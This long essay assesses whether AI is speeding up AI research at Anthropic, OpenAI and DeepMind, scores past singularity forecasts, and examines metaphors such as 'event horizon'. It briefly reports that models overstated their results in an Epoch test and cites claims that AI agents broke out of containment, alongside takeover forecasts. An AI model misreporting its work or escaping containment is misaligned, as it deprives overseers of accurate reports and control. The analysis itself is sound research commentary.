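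METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other changes add 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but it thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

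Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so "about twice as fast" is largely a judgement. There is good reason to take that judgement seriously, because METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and was free to reveal that the company had removed evidence.

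Someone who watched only the public models could easily have missed the acceleration. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best public models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models of the older kind gained only 6 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a recent change of pace at Anthropic is clear only if one includes the models the company had kept for its own use.

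### Anthropic's own threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic has set for itself. The company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, but the method is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR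 agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

At the beginning of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had concluded a few days earlier that the observed speed-up was already enough.

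Anthropic and Cotra can both be right, because the threshold counts as crossed if a doubling is either observed or expected. But an expected doubling is a forecast, so it isn't evidence that the doubling has happened.

### From twofold progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

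1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of each chip. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. To find better methods, researchers need to do experiments as well as think. If work and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on methods depends on the square root of each. Tripling that progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much work.
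3. Researchers who go faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace.

Cotra concludes that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, though she thinks the figure could be much higher or lower. She compares the speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams work less efficiently.

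The result is very sensitive to the second step. If work counted for only a third and computing power for two-thirds, tripling the progress on methods would take 27 times as much work. Cotra mentions that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. In 2025, Altman wrote that scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive. Mowshowitz relates that Hanson responded by asking why their wages hadn't risen to match. One possible answer is that wages take years to adjust.

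### Results from other laboratories

In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that its human researchers worked. OpenAI counted running time, so an agent that spent eight hours on a useless experiment would still add a full day. The subheading of *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless describes this as agents doing three days' work for each human day.

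OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such numbers, because the tasks that agents do worst would take up more and more of the researchers' time and experiments need computing power. Agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied a lot with the type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the programming tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

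Suppose a researcher spends twenty hours a week on each of these two jobs, and that each task an agent completes takes the researcher no time, while each failure adds none. The checks then take 4.2 hours and the programming 15, so the researcher finishes the week's work in about half the time. But programming now makes up 78% of the remaining work, and even perfect agents for checking would save only another 4.2 hours.

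Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors.

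These two statements conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a laboratory used to make ten units of progress a year, but its researchers can now make only seven without AI because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If AI adds three units, it is responsible for almost a third of the gains, but the pace hasn't changed. Progress may also have picked up after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

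In October, Epoch AI ran a harder test, asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. The test covered only one problem, so it can't show how often AI would fail at others, but it is evidence that models that are good at carrying out research can still be bad at thinking of what to try.

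### Why these results can all be true

| Who | What they measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Change in the pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice as fast |
| Anthropic | Whether it observes or expects a doubling due to AI | Yes, on expectation |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone | 46%, up from 23% |
| Google DeepMind | Change in its own pace | No significant speed-up |
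| Epoch AI | How much of a human method's gain AI could match | 15% and 2% |

In a hypothetical laboratory, people think of new methods, and AI writes the code, runs the experiments and watches for faults. If people used to spend most of their time on that work, the pace of progress might well double. The AI agents would finish about half of their tasks alone, and the same AI could still fail badly when asked for an original idea. A second laboratory with similar AI might see no acceleration, perhaps because a shortage of chips was already delaying its experiments.

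AI has probably begun to speed up the work of improving AI, at least at Anthropic, but it can't yet do all of that work. This meets Anthropic's definition of a threshold, but not a definition that requires AI to build its successors without people. It's also still unclear whether this self-improvement will keep accelerating.

### How to recognise a runaway loop

METR compared the pace of AI progress before October 2025 with the pace since then. Comparing two periods can't show whether a feedback loop is making progress accelerate continually, because the pace might have increased only once. Reasoning models seem to have caused a one-time increase like this in 2024, and Epoch AI's index of public models has risen in a straight line since then.

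In a runaway loop, the pace would keep rising because each improvement brought the next one sooner, so evaluators would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly. Progress at twice the old pace in 2026, 2027 and 2028 would mean that AI had made research faster but steady, while progress at two, four and then eight times the old pace might mean that the loop was running away. Evaluators would also have to rule out that the company had simply bought more chips or hired more people.

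An index of AI ability is a poor test for runaway growth, because a different scale could turn a straight line into a curve. It would be better to track how much computing power a company needs to train a model of some fixed ability. Suppose better methods halved this amount in twelve months, then again in six, and again in three. Each halving is the same proportional saving, so the shrinking intervals don't depend on anyone's scale of intelligence. They would meet the condition for runaway growth, which is a percentage growth rate that rises with the level already reached.

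Evaluators could test AI's part in this by giving each new model the same chips and no human help, then asking it to cut the cost further from where the previous model stopped. If each model halved the cost again in less time than the one before, AI would be improving faster than the remaining ideas were getting harder to find.

The measurements would have to be much more precise than those of 2026. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a speed-up of 2 from one of 2.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

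Waiting for certainty would use up most of the available time. In the example, the first three halvings take 21 months, and if the pattern continued, all the later ones would fit into the next three months. Some shortage would slow progress before then, but a great deal could still happen in three months, which is not much longer than the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

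## How past forecasts have fared

For more than sixty years, people have predicted when superhuman AI would arrive, and some of those dates have passed. A forecaster can be wrong about when something will happen and still describe it well, so it is fairer to score dates and descriptions separately.

### The dates

In 1965, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast failed, though not badly. That phrase can mean a probability as low as 51%, and almost half of all forecasts made at 51% should be expected to fail.

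Vinge made two forecasts in March 1993, and the deadline for only one has passed. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes that one, which is the famous one: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in March 2023, when the best AI systems could write a decent essay but were not superhuman at most things. A defender could argue that "technological means" covers only the hardware, and that there were already enough chips but nobody knew how to use them to create superhuman intelligence. But if the forecast is read that way, it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against it.

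Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His record is better than Good's, though a 25-year window is also easier to hit. Von Foerster's forecast that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 was wrong, and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are still in the future.

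### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge also described signs that would show whether a singularity was on its way. He gave some in 1993, more in his 1998 replies to critics, and a few in a talk at a futurist conference (Vinge 2005).

| Symptom | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automation moves into higher-level jobs | Came true |
| Technological unemployment becomes real and lasting | Has not happened |
| Ideas spread faster, and radical ones become commonplace | Too vague to score |
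| The most powerful systems are best described in biological terms | Mostly came true, a little late |
| The best research groups are no longer short of scientists | Partly true, in AI research |
| Hardware outruns software (a sign that no singularity is coming) | Has not happened |

Automation has clearly moved up to more skilled work. In 1993, Vinge's examples of advanced tools were programs for algebra and technical drawing. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at many software companies and proving famous theorems. But people who expect no singularity would have predicted something similar. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 50% chance, and thinks this shift had a 90% chance of happening if one was coming and an 80% chance otherwise. Seeing the shift should raise their estimate only to 53%.

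Lasting unemployment would be much stronger evidence, but it hasn't happened. Vinge meant more than jobs moving from one industry to another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) found no large effects on employment or output so far. Radiologists are the usual example of a profession that was expected to disappear but didn't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make them obsolete and has since admitted that he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that one reason for the delay is that current models lack basic abilities to learn. He says that anyone who expects them to take over all office work has misunderstood what automating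 a job requires.

I don't see how anyone could score the claim about ideas without some measure, such as the number of years between an idea's first publication and its acceptance by half of the specialists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives it some support in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites together and solved the greatest open problems in mathematics. All of this has now happened, and he complains that people say of course AI can do such things. That is a radical idea becoming commonplace. However, experts were still disputing Good's 1965 argument sixty years later.

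The biological symptom is Vinge's most impressive success. He wrote in 1998 that he would bet against a singularity if engineers went on designing large systems by deterministic methods. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought one was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Neural networks became the dominant approach to AI during the 2010s. Developers now train these systems instead of writing out their rules, and researchers run experiments to find out how they behave. Vaid turned to psychology to predict whether AI agents would copy one another's cheating. Vinge also thought people would accept some animal unpredictability in systems that lives depend on, as they always have with working dogs. Driverless cars, which use trained networks to recognise pedestrians, are an early case.

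Sandberg had argued that a shortage of skilled people would slow growth. Vinge replied that if a singularity was developing, the most effective research groups would not suffer crippling shortages of this kind. This has begun to happen at AI companies. According to Anthropic figures reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But people still have to supply most of the new ideas and decide what is worth doing, and there is much less evidence about other sciences.

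The last symptom would have been evidence against Vinge's forecast. If better hardware kept producing only slightly better software, as in his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", he expected large software projects to fail and demand for hardware to fall behind supply. Large projects do fail, but he accepted that some would fail in any case. Demand for hardware has instead outgrown supply, and computing power is so scarce that the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else for most of it in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026). We can't test the mock law because Vinge never specified how to measure the effectiveness of software, an omission he admitted was a "bungle".

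In 2005, he also described the two kinds of take-off. A hard one might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. In a soft one, people might not agree on when it began or ended. The argument over whether Altman was right to say "we're now, like, in the singularity" fits a soft take-off very well. This doesn't rule out a hard take-off later, but given the warning signs on Aaronson's list, one could no longer come without precursors.

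### Ninety-five dated predictions

Good and Vinge are only two forecasters, and people remember them partly because their ideas turned out to be interesting. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides a more systematic record. It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match people at mental work. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to one year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

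The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction. Vinge's forecast fits this pattern, since the midpoint of his window is 2017, 24 years after his talk. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and these had looked much like the others when people made them.

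Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory seems to be false. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority". Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

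Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% chose a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups differed, though each was small. The preference for dates about twenty years away appeared in every group except the last.

This record doesn't show that a new prediction of twenty years is wrong. Someone who makes that prediction every year will eventually be right. People who expect AI in twenty years have more reason to publish a prediction than people who expect it in three hundred, so the published dates may not represent what most researchers thought.

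Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why experts would do badly at predicting when AI will arrive. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can learn from thousands of such results, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2020 got no feedback for 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that people can estimate how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have an insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude produced fourteen years later.

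Forecasters can do better on smaller questions with nearer dates. Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the scientists had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, mostly on world politics. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

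| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much less than happened. They overestimated carbon capture, though, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

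Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This result supports extrapolating from trends, at least over two or three years. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or disasters that were always unlikely.

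The institute now also runs a monthly survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers was further off, with a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind.

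### Todd's scoring

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. He included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
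| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when progress can multiply them. The same amount of progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would then take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

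Other records are more mixed, and at least one group of forecasters mostly got 2025 right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, fairly close on two other tests, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking.

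The loudest forecasters tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad had come true. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, and the site picks predictions because they are loud. Todd agrees that company leaders were the exception to his rule, and suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen months.

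Forecasters of every kind were overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

Forecasts about the economy were more accurate than forecasts about the tests. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Forecasters therefore seem able to be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do in a year but roughly right about how much it will affect most people's lives.

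### Opinion in November 2026

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind over about three months, largely because of what had happened in mathematics.

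Patel had to explain why AI's success in mathematics should carry over to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI could prove theorems but had shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, because a company needs only a recipe that produces better models, not a beautiful theory behind it. An AI system that tirelessly combines ideas from neighbouring subjects might find many such recipes. This argument is reasonable, but testing an idea about training can take a lot of scarce computing power, whereas checking a proof takes little.

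Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected AI in 2027 to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

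Others expected even faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one in three chance that, unless developers slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The AI 2027 team had moved its dates later at the end of 2025, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mostly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. All of the team's forecasters now expected that in 2027 a company would be better off with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

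These forecasters follow AI closely and have seen much the same evidence, yet their best guesses range from 2027 to 2040. Some have also moved their dates by years within a few months. Any single date is therefore best read as the middle of a very wide range.

### Errors about pace

AI progress is hard to predict even a year ahead. In August 2025, Todd, who was well informed and more bullish than most, forecast a test score for a year later and was wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Anthropic's threshold was crossed only near the end of that period, if at all, so superhuman minds don't explain his error.

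But the same errors don't support Vinge much. Most of the mistakes about AI were in one direction, and a forecaster can correct for a steady bias. Todd believes he had done this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. If nobody could know anything about the subject, correcting a bias wouldn't have helped.

The accuracy of past forecasts doesn't show whose account of the world after the threshold is right, because every forecast scored so far is about a world that people still run. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. So we can't simply adopt the best short-range forecaster's view of the far future.

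There is also reason to think later forecasts will be harder. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was much better on technology than on society. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then teams of agents. He also got the approximate size of 2024's largest training run right. But people who ask about life after the threshold mostly want to know about social questions such as politics and culture.

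### A fair test

Testing forecasts about life after the threshold would require collecting them beforehand and defining the threshold precisely enough that everyone could agree when AI had crossed it. One definition might be that AI does all the research at a leading company for three months without human help.

The questions would also have to be conditional on AI crossing the threshold. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of mass unemployment by 2035 may think that AI is unlikely to cross the threshold by then, or that it will but people will keep their jobs. If the question is instead "Five years after the threshold, how many adults will have paid work?", a mistake about the date can't make the answer wrong. Forecasters could give their dates separately, and if AI never crossed the threshold, nobody would score the conditional questions.

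METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) was a small step in this direction. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI reached certain hypothetical levels of skill at AI research. Eighteen people are far too few, but the method is right. AI could supply many more forecasts, since the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still have to test AI forecasters on.

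The judges would need to compare forecasts with simple rules, such as "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", because a forecaster who can't beat those hasn't shown special insight. They should also score each subject separately, because forecasts about prices and physical limits might do much better than forecasts about culture.

Testing Vinge's view would require a different kind of score. If he is right, many of the questions will stop making sense, as a question about voter turnout would in a country where citizens can copy themselves. The judges should therefore count the questions they can no longer answer. They should also list the ten most important events after the threshold and check how many appeared in any question. If the forecasters had missed nine of the ten, their good scores on the other questions would count for little.

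AI has already overtaken people at many kinds of mathematical proof, so forecasters could practise before the threshold by predicting what mathematicians will be paid to do in 2030 and how many students will want to become mathematicians. This would be much easier than predicting life beyond the threshold, because the society mathematicians live in still works in familiar ways. If forecasters failed anyway, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about a world where every profession had changed at once.

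## What the metaphors do to expectations

Few people read forecasters' probabilities, but most hear that AI will explode or take off, or that the world has passed an event horizon. Each phrase carries assumptions about how fast events will move, whether anyone can steer them, whether people can go back and how far ahead they can see. Listeners can absorb these assumptions without hearing an argument for them.

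### What each image implies

The table takes each image in its ordinary or scientific sense, which writers on AI don't always follow.

| Image | Speed | Control | Way back | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Sudden, at one point | Not specified | Not specified | Fails at that point |
| Event horizon | Not specified | Nobody inside can leave | None | Outsiders see nothing beyond it |
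| Explosion | Very fast | None once it starts | None | Damage is certain, details aren't |
| Take-off | Fast, after a run-up | A pilot steers | A plane can land | The crew knows the destination |
| Wall | Not specified | Not specified | People can turn round | None past the wall |
| Fog | As slow as the driver likes | The driver steers | People can turn round | Good nearby, poor far off |
| Avalanche | Slow to start, then fast | Only at the start | None | Direction yes, moment no |
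| Smooth curve | Steady percentage growth | Not specified | Not specified | Good while the curve holds |

"Explosion" and "take-off" often refer to the same transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, but they suggest different responses. Nobody can steer an explosion, so people who picture one will ask how to keep anyone from setting it off. A plane has a pilot, and its crew can abandon a take-off until the plane is going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. This image leads people to ask who is in control and when it will be too late to stop.

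Even the nuclear metaphor allows for control. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, Yudkowsky compared self-improving minds to "a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average. Nuclear power stations use the same chain reaction, but their engineers hold that average very close to one. Calling AI self-improvement an explosion therefore assumes that nobody will keep it under similar control.

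Writers also combine conflicting metaphors. In his 1993 talk, Vinge described an opaque wall across the future, an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and an avalanche that people might start in a better or worse way. The wall limits only what people can foresee, the runaway rules out control, and the avalanche allows a little control at the start. Vinge also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". In that case, they couldn't use the control that the avalanche metaphor allows.

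Altman's essay of June 2025 has a similar problem. He wrote that people had passed the event horizon, but also that they were "climbing the long arc of exponential technological progress" and that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". These metaphors conflict, because a climber can stop to rest and someone falling into a black hole cannot. Altman also promised intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the early days of nuclear power that Brin had used in 1998 as an example of misplaced faith in technology.

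People who expect slow change also use metaphors. Jedlička criticises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which small harms from AI accumulate until society collapses, like the frog that supposedly stays in a pan of water as it heats up. Real frogs usually jump out if they can, which fits Jedlička's objection that people would resist. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventors open a door but other people decide whether to walk through it. This image draws much more attention to human choice, but it leaves out competition, since a company may feel that it has little choice about adopting a technology once its rivals have done so.

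### Two meanings of "event horizon"

The guest editor who introduced Vinge's essay in the *Whole Earth Review* that year used the phrase "event horizon" for a boundary "beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". The phrase doesn't appear in Vinge's talk. Yudkowsky later named Vinge's school of thought "Event Horizon". Both used the phrase to mean that people on this side can't see what is on the other.

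Vinge, who had resisted the word "horizon" in 1998, later used it in the everyday sense of a place where things come into view. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon" (Vinge, 2005).

Twenty years later, the leaders of AI companies were using the phrase to describe their own position. Klainerman quotes Musk's statement of February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman's claim four months later to have passed it. Klainerman explains that an event horizon is a point of no return, and takes it to mean AI that can improve itself without people.

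Both meanings are physically accurate, but a traveller notices nothing on entering a very large black hole. This suits Altman's account better than Vinge's, because Altman was trying to explain why the world still felt normal. Vinge expected the old human rules to stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", which would be hard to miss. He also thought that ordinary people would remain baffled after the change, whereas a traveller inside the horizon can still see their surroundings.

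The rest of black hole physics fits Altman's expectations much less well. In the simplest kind of black hole, one that doesn't rotate, everything that crosses the horizon inevitably reaches the centre. A traveller who fell into one with a billion times the Sun's mass would get there within about four hours. Altman hoped that people would pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence, so he presumably didn't mean this part. But a listener who takes the point of no return seriously could reasonably conclude that laws to slow AI down are a waste of effort. Altman has since asked for limits on AI self-improvement, which would make little sense if it were already too late to change course.

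Newspaper readers tend to get several meanings of "singularity" together. Sanders, writing for *Newsweek* in December 2026, defined it as a turning point at which AI advances so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Speed, control and foresight are separate questions, as Bostrom pointed out in 1998 about a similar combination of ideas. A reader who accepts this definition and sees good evidence that AI research is speeding up may assume that the loss of control and understanding has begun too.

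### A beast and a virus

The best-known experiments on whether such images change people's minds are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, the "beast" group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, in 74% of their answers, compared with 56% for the "virus" group. The other answers favoured reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that had influenced them most, and nearly all the others pointed to the figures.

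Four further experiments helped to explain the result.

- A single word was enough. When the two reports differed only in "beast" or "virus", enforcement got 71% and 54%.
- The word had no effect outside the report. Some people had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read a version that contained neither, and the two groups then gave almost the same answers.
- The metaphor influenced what people wanted to find out next. In the "beast" group, 40% chose to look into the police or the prisons, compared with 22% in the "virus" group.
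- The metaphor had no effect on that choice when it came in the last sentence instead of the first.

People seem to use an early image to interpret whatever they read afterwards. If this also holds for writing about AI, the word "singularity" would shape readers' expectations more in a headline than in the final paragraph.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, then found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and found no effect. They added a version that called crime just a "problem" and tried removing other suggestive phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of the experiments, they asked for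 people's views both before and after they read the report. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, so the fourth included 1,026 people. It still made no difference whether they read about a beast, a virus or a problem.

Reading a report about crime moved people toward enforcement on average, whatever the report called crime. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0, for choosing two reforms, to 2, for choosing two enforcement measures. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it.

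Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), that one of the five policies had changed its meaning. In 2011, people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this answer and combined the relevant data from the largest of the four experiments with their new data. Enforcement then got 34.0% in the "beast" group and 29.6% in the "virus" group. Under the old classification, their analysis had pointed the other way, with more support for enforcement in the "virus" group.

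An effect is weak evidence if it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer. Their next experiment was better because it offered only two policies, street patrols and school reform, that people were unlikely to confuse. Among the 521 participants, 61.0% of the "beast" group and 53.4% of the "virus" group preferred patrols. Political party mattered much more, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

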